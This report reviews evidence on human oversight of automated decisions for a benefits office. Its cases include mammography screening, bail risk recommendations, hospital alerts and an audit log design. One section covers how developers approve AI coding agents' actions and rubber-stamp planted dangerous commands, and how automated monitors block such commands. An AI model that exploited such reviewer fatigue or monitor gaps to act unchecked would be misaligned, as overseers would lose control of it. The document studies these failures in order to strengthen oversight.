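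Some researchers suggest telling reviewers that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they have not tested whether this helps. It could backfire in a benefits office, because case workers who hear that most deferred claims deserve refusal may stop looking for the ones that don't.

### Noticing that the system has failed

Many deferral rules rely on reviewers to notice if the system breaks down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper calls them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and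 none of the last ten.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when the AI was always wrong, so they did correct some of its mistakes. But afterwards only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. Designers often recommend this order to stop people from simply adopting the AI's answer, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who classified first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

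The group's accuracy before seeing the AI's answers did not decline significantly, so these participants could still judge heart sounds but gave up correct answers afterward. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to blame themselves for the growing disagreement.

The breakdown was faster and more complete than most real ones. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, which should have been a further warning but may have confused people. Even if asking case workers to record their own view first doesn't change their decisions, it lets an office count how often that view and the system's answer disagree. A sudden rise in disagreements would reveal a fault that no individual noticed.

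Experience only partly protects people from bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

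### Breast screening in Sweden

These experiments are short and artificial. The MASAI trial in Sweden measured what happened to real patients over two years. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the trial used an AI risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist still read every image, so the AI never decided a case alone.

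Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They reported on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two procedures. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). The trial therefore showed that the AI procedure was no worse on this measure, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

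According to epocrates, a medical reference service, screening with AI also caught a significantly larger share of cancers than standard double reading, which caught 73.8%, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Earlier analyses found that AI reduced reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

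The MASAI trial is the best evidence that a selective rule can save work without harming the people it affects. It can't show how radiologists responded to being sent a high-risk image, because the AI marked the images as well as assigning the readers. A hospital that used the AI only to assign readers might not get the same results.

The trial also included a way to count errors that nobody noticed at the time. A benefits office could do something similar by following up a random sample of decisions months later, when tax records or appeals have shown which were wrong.

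### Approval requests from AI agents

AI agents that write software defer to people many times a day. Before an agent deletes a file or sends data to another service, it may stop and request the developer's permission. The agent's software triggers these requests, and the developer can't skip them but can approve them without reading them.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide what an agent may do. The practitioners' decisions depended on how risky and far-reaching an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were most reluctant to allow destructive actions, access to sensitive data and anything outside the task.

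*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of these, 65% wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous. When developers intervened on their own initiative, the most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), compared with 34% who mentioned a risky command. An approval rule that covers only dangerous commands would therefore miss the problem these developers reported most often.

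Wu and colleagues listed seven kinds of agent action, such as reading passwords or using the internet, and 64% of developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully checked most of the code an agent wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who knew of none (70% compared with 43%), even after the researchers accounted for how much each person used agents.

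These are people's own reports, but product data show a similar pattern. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, described the problem as "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it reported that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task.

A careful reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. To test whether they were, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

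Auto mode, in which software rather than a person checks each action, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so using both checks would have raised the figure to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. Its testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, which probably made them less careful. The announcement does not give the share of safe commands that auto mode wrongly blocked, which an office would need to know before copying the approach.

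The testers' mistakes look like the prevalence effect, which the galaxy study did not find. Expectations may explain the difference. People sorting galaxies had no reason to expect mostly one kind, so a long run of the same kind made them doubt their answers. People approving commands expect nearly all of them to be safe, and each safe command reinforces that expectation.

Letting people set their own rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

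The group with standing rules blocked a smaller share of the seven unwanted actions, 20 percentage points below the group asked to approve every action and 14.5 points below the AI reviewer. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision until the action came up. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group. The study does not show why they approved more than the people asked about every action, but having set a rule may have made them feel protected.

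Experienced users seem to supervise differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they let the agent run without approving each step, but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. An approval rule might therefore require approval for whole plans, which people do reject, and separate approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may have approved out of fatigue.

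### What to pilot before launch

A pilot should use cases that the rule would defer and whose right answers the benefits office has established independently. The office could take past claims of this kind and randomly vary what case workers see: the claim alone, the claim with a message that the system has deferred, or the claim with that message and the system's answer. It should count wrong awards and wrong refusals separately, because an average can hide a rise in one of them, as it partly did with the hospital clinicians.

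Small pilots can detect only large effects. An office would need about 3,000 judgements for each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference like the 3.5 points in the wildlife study. With 300 for each version, it could expect to detect a difference of about 11 points, the size of the rise in missed treatments. Several judgements by the same person provide less information than the same number from different people, so the office would need somewhat more than these figures.

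The pilot queue should also have the mix of cases that the rule will produce, and each session should last a normal working day. The office can tell half the case workers what the mix is and compare the two groups' errors. An evenly mixed sample of fresh cases, judged by people at the start of their working day, would probably make the rule look better than it is.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes testing whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes by planting known errors and measuring how many they find. The office should plant some late in the session, since Anthropic's testers got worse as the number of requests grew. It should also plant enough errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, while catching 160 of 200 narrows the range to 74% to 85%. Planted claims must never lead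 to a real payment or refusal.

Part of the pilot should simulate a failing system, again on past claims. If most case workers don't report the failure, as in the heart-sound trial, the office can't rely on them to report real ones and will have to monitor the system's accuracy centrally.

The office should decide before the pilot which results would stop the launch. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: people working with the AI do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people without it. In the first block of their trial, when the AI was working well, participants were right 81% of the time and the AI 90%, so they failed the first standard. An office that keeps people in the process for accuracy should require the first standard. If it keeps them so that claimants get a hearing, it can accept the second, but the pilot must also check whether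 what claimants say affects case workers' decisions.

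## What happens when people are told to follow a deferral rule

A pilot can show how well case workers decide the claims they receive, but not whether they will keep following an instruction about when to accept the system's answer. American bail courts have years of records on how people respond to such instructions, because many judges receive a risk score and a recommendation they are free to reject.

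### Kentucky's bail rule

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what terms, often requiring the defendant to post money bail first. The state has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, a new law directed judges to presume release without money bail for every defendant with a low or moderate score, but made no recommendation for those with a high score. This made Kentucky one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions, according to The Intercept (2020).

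*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how the score was calculated from a points checklist, not by modern AI. A court officer answered yes-or-no questions about things like missed court dates, pending cases and past convictions, then added up the points. A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, and the judge heard about the case and decided in a few minutes. Judges were told the risk level but not the points.

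The case is still relevant to deferral rules for AI because the instruction has the same form, and a judge who hears only "moderate" over the phone can't tell whether it came from a checklist or a neural network. The comparison is weaker for AI systems that explain or argue for their answers, since people may respond differently to those.

Judges could override the presumption if they gave a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Because the rule allowed these overrides, Kentucky's override rates show how often judges set the presumption aside, not how often they disobeyed the law.

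### How little release rates changed

In a brief for the American Constitution Society, the economists Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimated that if judges had followed the presumption in every case, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It actually rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. Within a couple of years, the release rate had fallen below its level before the reform.

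Those figures count everyone released before trial, including people who paid bail. The presumption was for release without money bail. The median judge granted that in 37% of low- and moderate-risk cases and overruled the presumption in the rest.

Judges varied widely around the median. Some released more than 70% of these defendants without money bail, and others almost none. Practice also varied by county. In Boyd County, only 17% of defendants were released without money bail in 2018, according to *Justice on a Budget*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal. In *Disparate Justice*, the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy puts the share of cases with money bail at nearly 60% statewide and argues that where people live determines whether they stay in jail. The checklist gave two defendants with the same record the same score wherever police arrested them, but the score's effect depended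 on which judge took the call.

Stevenson and Doleac found much the same in Virginia, where a risk tool identifies low-risk, non-violent offenders whom judges might keep out of prison or jail. After courts across the state adopted it in 2002, the share of eligible offenders whom judges diverted to a lighter punishment went from 34% to 33%. The strictest judges diverted about 20% of the offenders recommended for diversion, and the most lenient almost 70%.

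Low adherence also makes a rule hard to evaluate. Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42% with no change in crime. That estimate applies when software makes the decisions. Kentucky instead gave its judges an instruction, and the 4-point rise there is almost no evidence of what would have happened if they had followed it. An office that plans to save staff time by telling case workers to accept certain answers needs to base its forecast on measured adherence rather than assume that everyone will comply.

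The Kentucky legislature had asked for a very large change. About 90% of cases in Albright's data had low or moderate scores, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. The legislature's cut-off covered scores below 14, while one that matched existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The checklist ranked defendants by risk, but nothing in it implied a cut-off of 14. The legislature decided how much risk the courts should accept.

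### Why judges changed at all

Albright tried to measure the effect of the recommendation alone. Most reforms introduce a risk score and a recommendation together, so nobody can tell which one changed decisions. In Kentucky, judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011, and the method of calculating it stayed the same until mid-2013. The only change in June 2011 was the addition of a recommendation for scores below 14.

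This allowed a comparison of defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who posed nearly the same risk. Before the reform, those just below were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get "lenient bail", Albright's term for a decision not to require money. That gap existed because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high", and because defendants just above the cut-off more often had a felony conviction. After the reform the gap was 12.7 points, and the recommendation appears to account for the 6.2-point increase. That is an increase of nearly 40% relative to the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who received lenient bail.

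The reform also required judges to hear the risk level, which some may have skipped before, and this could explain part of the 6.2-point effect. Albright estimated how often judges had already used risk levels by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label's effect there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases. The other 20% could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, an increase of 30 to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

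The range accounts for this one complication but not for chance variation. The data from before the reform cover less than three months, so the true effect could lie outside the range.

Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, and found that lenient bail for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Judges could already see without a score that these people were low-risk, which suggests that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk.

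Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes cheaper for the judge. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant misses court or is rearrested after release without bail, and *M* what that would cost the judge in reputation. Let *q* be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge grants lenient bail when

*p* × *M* < *q* × *D*, or equivalently *p* < *q* × *D*/*M*.

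Suppose *q* is 50%, *D* is 10 and *M* is 50, in arbitrary units of embarrassment. The judge then releases defendants whose chance of misconduct is below 10%. If a recommendation lets the judge point to the legislature when something goes wrong, *M* might fall to 25, and the judge would release anyone below 20% without having changed their view of any defendant's risk.

Albright gives supporting anecdotes. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people, and critics objected in part that the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

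The data are stronger evidence that judges were not responding to new information about risk than that they feared blame. Judges may have complied because they thought the legislature was entitled to decide how lenient bail should be. Some may have wanted to avoid giving a reason, even a two-word one. Like fear of blame, both explanations predict more lenient bail below the cut-off and no change above it.

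These results are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's. Albright found that the reform raised the share of low- and moderate-risk cases given lenient bail by about 15 percentage points, from 31% to about 46%. Judges still set money bail in more than half of these cases, although the rule's default was lenient bail. Full adherence would have required a rise of 69 points, so the actual rise was a little over a fifth of that.

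The two studies also measure different outcomes, lenient bail and releases. If a judge drops a $500 bail requirement for a defendant who could have paid it, lenient bail increases but releases do not, because the defendant would have been released anyway. Albright's sample ends in mid-2013 and excludes offences for which, under the same law, police were told to issue a citation instead of making an arrest. Stevenson and Doleac followed release rates for longer and saw the gains disappear.

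### A gap between Black and white defendants

When people follow a rule only some of the time, it can benefit some groups more than others. Albright first studied this in 2019, and *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias*, another Kentucky Law Journal article, summarises the findings. After the reform, judges were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level. Before the reform, there was no visible racial gap in release at that level.

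In a later draft, Albright reports that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail even if every judge had followed the recommendation. The actual gap after the reform was 9.3 points.

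Most of the gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, regardless of the defendant's race, rather than because individual judges treated Black defendants more harshly. When Albright accounted for each judge's overall response to the reform, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. For every 10-point increase in the share of Black defendants, a judge's response was about 4 points smaller.

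An invented example shows how judges who each treat everyone alike can produce a gap:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Lenient bail for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 950 | 50 | 60% |
| Judge B | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Both judges | 1,550 | 450 | 52% of white, 42% of Black defendants |

An office that checked each judge separately for bias would find none here. The Black defendants in the example are still worse off, because they did not get the same treatment as everyone else with their score, as they should have under the rule.

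It is unclear why these judges responded less. Albright (2024) suggests that a recommendation may offer less political cover in racially mixed places. The April 2025 version of the paper leaves the racial analysis out of its main text. Stevenson's earlier study of the same reform also suggests that place matters, because the change in racial disparities disappeared once the analysis allowed for a separate trend in each court.

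In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether individuals follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, a bias they call "selective adherence." In an experiment with 904 people in the Netherlands, participants tended to do this, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The bias did not appear in a similar experiment with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If they are right, civil servants tested later might show the bias.

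### Whether overrides make decisions better

The Kentucky studies measure how often judges departed from a recommendation but not whether they were right to do so. Low adherence would be desirable if judges overrode the score only when they knew something it didn't account for.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Each judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The scores again came from adding up points, though they were about as predictive as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

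A simple comparison of judges with the algorithm is difficult because some outcomes are missing. If a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Using best-case and worst-case guesses for the missing outcomes is useless here because the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could still be anything from 0% to 98%.

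Angelova and colleagues solved this problem by using the court's near-random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose that among defendants with scores below some cut-off, one judge releases 80%, and 14% of those released miss court or are rearrested. Another judge releases 90%, and 16% of those released do. The two judges see similar defendants, so the higher rate comes from the extra people the second judge released. Extending a straight line through these two points to a judge who releases everyone gives 18%, which estimates the rate if the algorithm released all defendants below that cut-off. Many judges released nearly everyone with lower scores, so the line usually did not have to extend far.

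The researchers repeated this for many cut-offs and compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Because the release rates match, a judge's strictness doesn't affect the comparison, and a judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants' risk differently.

On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

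The better judges overrode about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They were also similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement.

The better judges stood out for their use of facts that the algorithm ignored. These "private" facts included whether the defendant was homeless, the details of the charge and any warning from the court officer. Most judges decided from the report before the hearing, so the facts were largely available to all of them. To test whether judges used the facts well, the researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The better judges outperformed the model of their group, so the extra facts were helping them. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs.

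The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the court officer's warnings, which predict more. They also set money bail more often. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk people, but misconduct rates did not detectably improve. In a survey, they put far more importance on demographic factors such as race than the better judges did, who put more on mental health, drug problems and ability to pay.

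The comparison assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city allows them no other aim, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or only missed court dates. The same method could label a humane decision as a bad prediction in a benefits office, where a case worker may properly consider hardship as well as accuracy.

Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, but the researchers can't reliably identify them because their estimates, though good enough for the group, are mostly too imprecise for individuals. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override would have trouble picking them, even with more than three years of records.

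Research in other fields has also mostly found that overrides do harm. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overruled a test's recommendations made worse hires. But they also cite one in which doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medicines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, found more value in discretion. It used data from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where software flags students who may be in trouble and advisers choose how to help. About two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly targeted using context the software lacked, such as a student's money problems. The advisers could talk to students and look into their circumstances, whereas the bail judges typically asked the defendant nothing in a hearing of under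 five minutes. The advisers also chose how to respond to an alert, which leaves more room for judgement than choosing between release and jail. The statistical test shows that advisers used extra knowledge, but it does not show that each intervention worked.

### Breaking a rule by agreeing with the machine

People can break a deferral rule by relying on the system too little, as when a judge sets money bail against a recommendation, or by relying on it too much. Many American police forces tell officers to treat a facial recognition match only as a lead and to find other evidence before they arrest anyone. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), the Washington Post examined records from 23 police departments. Fifteen had arrested people after a software match, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this violated the department's own policy.

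No officer in these cases overrode anything, so a count of overrides would have missed them all. Automation bias is one likely reason officers skipped the extra step. Another is that finding a second piece of evidence takes time, and they already had a match. The newspaper looked at departments with detailed records, so its figures don't show how common the practice is nationally or what share of matches officers did check.

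In both Kentucky and these police departments, officials did what suited their existing incentives. Judges were supposed to trust the rating more, but an elected judge has more to fear from releasing someone than from jailing them. Detectives were supposed to trust it less, but they are under pressure to make an arrest.

### Telling the reasons apart

When staff don't follow a deferral rule, their office needs to know why, because different reasons call for different responses. Staff may know something the system doesn't, disagree with the rule's purpose, fear blame, or be biased or inconsistent.

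| Reason for departing | What the records would show | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Overrides lead to better outcomes than the rule's answer would have | Remove the extra facts from some files and see whether overrides get worse |
| Disagreement with the aim | Overrides nearly all go one way, and staff rank cases much as the system does | Move the cut-off closer to existing practice and see whether overrides fall |
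| Fear of blame | Overrides towards the safer choice increase when mistakes become more visible | Tell some staff that the office will answer for decisions that follow the rule |
| Bias or noise | Overrides vary with race or the time of day but do not improve outcomes | Change only the name on a file, or show the same person the same file twice |

Disagreement about the aim seems to explain part of what happened in Kentucky. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail and set a cut-off far from what judges were used to, and judges drifted back to their old release rates. In Virginia, judges similarly disagreed with how the risk tool treated young offenders. They tended to be lenient with them because they considered them less to blame, while the tool gave them higher risk scores because young people reoffend more often. A judge who overrides the tool because he or she considers a young offender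 less to blame has not made a prediction error.

Some evidence also supports fear of blame. Stevenson and Doleac note that judges give harsher sentences as re-election approaches, although the election has nothing to do with the defendant. They also point to New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. Two successive governors supported the reform. The state changed much else about bail at the same time, so the comparison is only suggestive.

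The same behaviour can have more than one explanation. Angelova and colleagues treat the weaker judges' reaction to another defendant's violent arrest as noise, meaning that a vivid but irrelevant event distorted the judges' view of risk. Albright points out that the reaction could also come from fear of blame, if such an arrest makes the public watch judges more closely. If the reaction were just as strong after arrests that newspapers did not cover, noise would be the better explanation.

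Staff's own explanations help only if they are specific. A staff member who writes "flight risk" could be relying on a fact about the defendant, a general preference for caution, worry about the next election or a prejudice. An explanation such as "has missed two court dates in Ohio that are not on the record" can be checked, and it makes clear that the staff member claims to know something the record doesn't show.

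None of these studies randomly assigned people to receive either a stated rule for when to follow an AI system or no rule, then compared how often each group acted as the rule required. The Kentucky law took effect for every judge on the same day. All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city worked under the same recommendations, and the Dutch participants received advice but no rule about when to take it. The experiment with AI agents described earlier came closer, but its participants wrote their own rules, and most of those rules only postponed the decision.

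A benefits office could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. It would randomly assign case workers to three groups, all of which see the system's answers. The first group would get no instruction, the second would get the rule, and the third would get the rule and a written promise that the office will take responsibility for any decision that follows it. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the instruction. Comparing the last two would show how much of the remaining departure from the rule comes from fear of blame. The office should track the results for at least a year or two, since Kentucky's early gains had disappeared by then.

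## Enforcing a rule and checking whether it is followed

The simplest check on a deferral rule is to count how many cases people review, but the total can look right even when staff skip many required reviews. Suppose a benefits office's rule sends 200 of 1,000 claims to case workers. If they review 150 of those and 90 claims that the rule left to the system, the total is 240, even though they skipped 50 required reviews.

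| | Staff reviewed | System decided alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule requires review | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Rule leaves the claim to the system | 90 | 710 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The review rate is 24%, close to the planned 20%, but staff missed 50 required reviews, a quarter of the total. If the system errs in 30% of those 50 claims, it makes 15 mistakes. Reviewers who err in 12% of such claims would have made six, so the missed reviews add nine expected errors.

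The 90 extra reviews may not make up for this. They cost £360 at £4 each, and if the system errs in 3% of those claims and reviewers err in 6%, the reviews add about three errors. They could still help if staff picked claims where they had noticed a problem, so an auditor should check how those claims turned out.

A single adherence figure can also mislead. Staff did what the rule required in 860 of the 1,000 claims, or 86%, but in 710 of those they only had to leave the claim to the system. The office should report separately that staff carried out 75% of the required reviews and left 89% of the other claims to the system.

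### Who misses reviews, and whose cases they miss

Suppose the 200 required reviews came from two offices, and some of the claimants needed an interpreter.

| Office | Reviews done, claimants who need an interpreter | Reviews done, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| North | 19 of 20 | 76 of 80 |
| South | 33 of 60 | 22 of 40 |
| Both | 52 of 80 (65%) | 98 of 120 (82%) |

Claimants who need an interpreter go without a review more often because most of them live in South's area, where staff skip 45% of reviews whether or not the claimant needs an interpreter. As with the Kentucky judges, checking each office separately would show no bias. A manager who saw only the bottom row might order training on working with interpreters, when the problem may be that South has too few case workers.

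The office should be more cautious with figures for individual reviewers. If 20 reviewers each have ten required reviews and the same 25% chance of missing each one, one or two of them will probably miss five or more by chance. The office should collect several months of records before it singles anyone out.

To produce these breakdowns, the office needs a log entry for every claim, including those that nobody reviewed. Each entry should record:

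- what the rule required, with the version of the rule and the cut-off in force that day;
- the system's answer and confidence, and whether the reviewer saw them before deciding;
- who decided, at which office, when, and how long they had the file open;
- the decision, any override and the reason for it;
- the eventual outcome, such as a successful appeal.

Auditors also need a way to link the log to claimants' characteristics, though reviewers don't need to see them. Software should work out what the rule required, because staff who overlook a required review won't record that they missed it. If the rule depends on something only a person would notice, such as an odd pay arrangement, a second person has to apply the rule to a sample of files. The law already requires some offices to keep such records.

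### Routing, reasons and signatures

Routing by software would have prevented all 50 missed reviews, but software enforces a mistaken rule just as reliably as a good one. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of hospital software, mentions an alert that was nearly impossible to get past and caused clinically important delays in treatment. Software also can't make reviewers read the files it delivers, as the approval figures for coding agents showed.

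A softer method is to let staff depart from the rule but require a written reason. Researchers tested this on 248 clinicians in Boston and Los Angeles who sometimes prescribed antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics don't help. The rule was a medical guideline and involved no AI. In the pilot, described in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, an alert asked for a justification that colleagues would see in the patient's record. If the clinician left it blank, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". The alert did not appear for patients whose conditions exempted them from the guideline.

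The small pilot found no effect. In the main trial, written reasons cut inappropriate prescribing by 7.0 percentage points more than in the control group, according to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. In another group, monthly emails comparing doctors' prescribing with that of the best performers cut inappropriate prescribing by 5.2 points more than in the control group, according to AAFP, the American family doctors' association. Suggestions of other treatments had no significant effect.

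The researchers then switched everything off and watched for a year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing:

| Group | When the trial ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written reasons | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |

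Only the peer-comparison group was still significantly better than the control group. The researchers suggest that clinicians soon noticed when the prompts for reasons stopped, while the comparisons with peers may have changed how they saw themselves. All the clinicians had volunteered, so staff who resent a rule might respond less.

This kind of feedback takes little work once a log exists. A benefits office could send each reviewer a monthly list of the required reviews they missed and the outcomes of their overrides. It should not simply rank staff by how often they override, because reviewers with unusual cases may have good reason to override more often.

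Staff can also treat required reasons as a formality. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals, where staff could pick a reason from a menu of eleven. They picked none in 37.7% of cases and "physician approved override" in another 43.3%, which doesn't explain why the alert was overridden. They typed their own reason in under 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

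The number of prompts probably matters. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large American health system where alerts interrupted hospital staff 53,106 times a month, taking up about 71 hours of their time. That is less than five seconds per alert, too little for much thought. An office should therefore ask for reasons only where it intends to read them.

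A short list of permitted reasons may reveal more about why people override a rule than an open text box. In hospitals, nurses can override a medicine cabinet's controls to take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports a proposal to allow overrides only for listed reasons, which would also help managers find out why nurses use them. Likely causes of unnecessary overrides included queues at the cabinets and confusion about which overrides were allowed.

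Requiring a second signature takes the most staff time. If two reviewers each err in 12% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1.4%, but they disagree in 21%, and someone has to settle those cases. If the second reviewer copies the first, the error rate stays at 12% even though the office pays for two reviews.

Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the practice, reports that nurses carried out between about half and nearly all of the required checks. An earlier review it cites found insufficient evidence that a second check reduces errors. Studies often counted a check as done if someone had documented it, whether or not the second nurse had checked independently. Nurses skipped checks when they were busy, no colleague was free or the risk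 seemed low.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called the second check of medication "performative at best". One nurse asked why a dose that had been right on Wednesday had to go through the whole process again. An office that wants a real second opinion should require it for only a few cases, hide the first reviewer's answer from the second reviewer and allow time for the review.

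### A limited number of overrides

An office can also give each case worker a fixed number of overrides per month. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out how to use such a budget. In their model, the default rule gives a scarce resource, such as a housing place, to the neediest household, and an override gives it to another household that would benefit more.

Let Δ be the gain from overriding the rule in the present case. Let *V*(*n*, *k*) be the best total benefit the case worker can expect from the *n* cases still to come with *k* overrides left. The case worker should override now if

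Δ ≥ *V*(*n*, *k*) − *V*(*n*, *k* − 1).

The right-hand side is the value of saving the override. With one override left and one case to come, this value is the average gain from using the override on the next case.

How quickly a sensible person uses up a budget of overrides depends on how the gains from overriding are spread across cases. Suppose that in one office, half the cases offer no gain and the other half offer a gain of 10. In a second office, half offer no gain, 45% offer a gain of 2 and 5% offer a gain of 82. The average gain is 5 in both, so a case worker with one override left and one more case to come after the current one should use it now only if the current case offers a gain of at least 5. That is true of half the cases in the first office but only 5% in the second. Doubling every gain would not change these shares, because the value of saving the override would double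 too.

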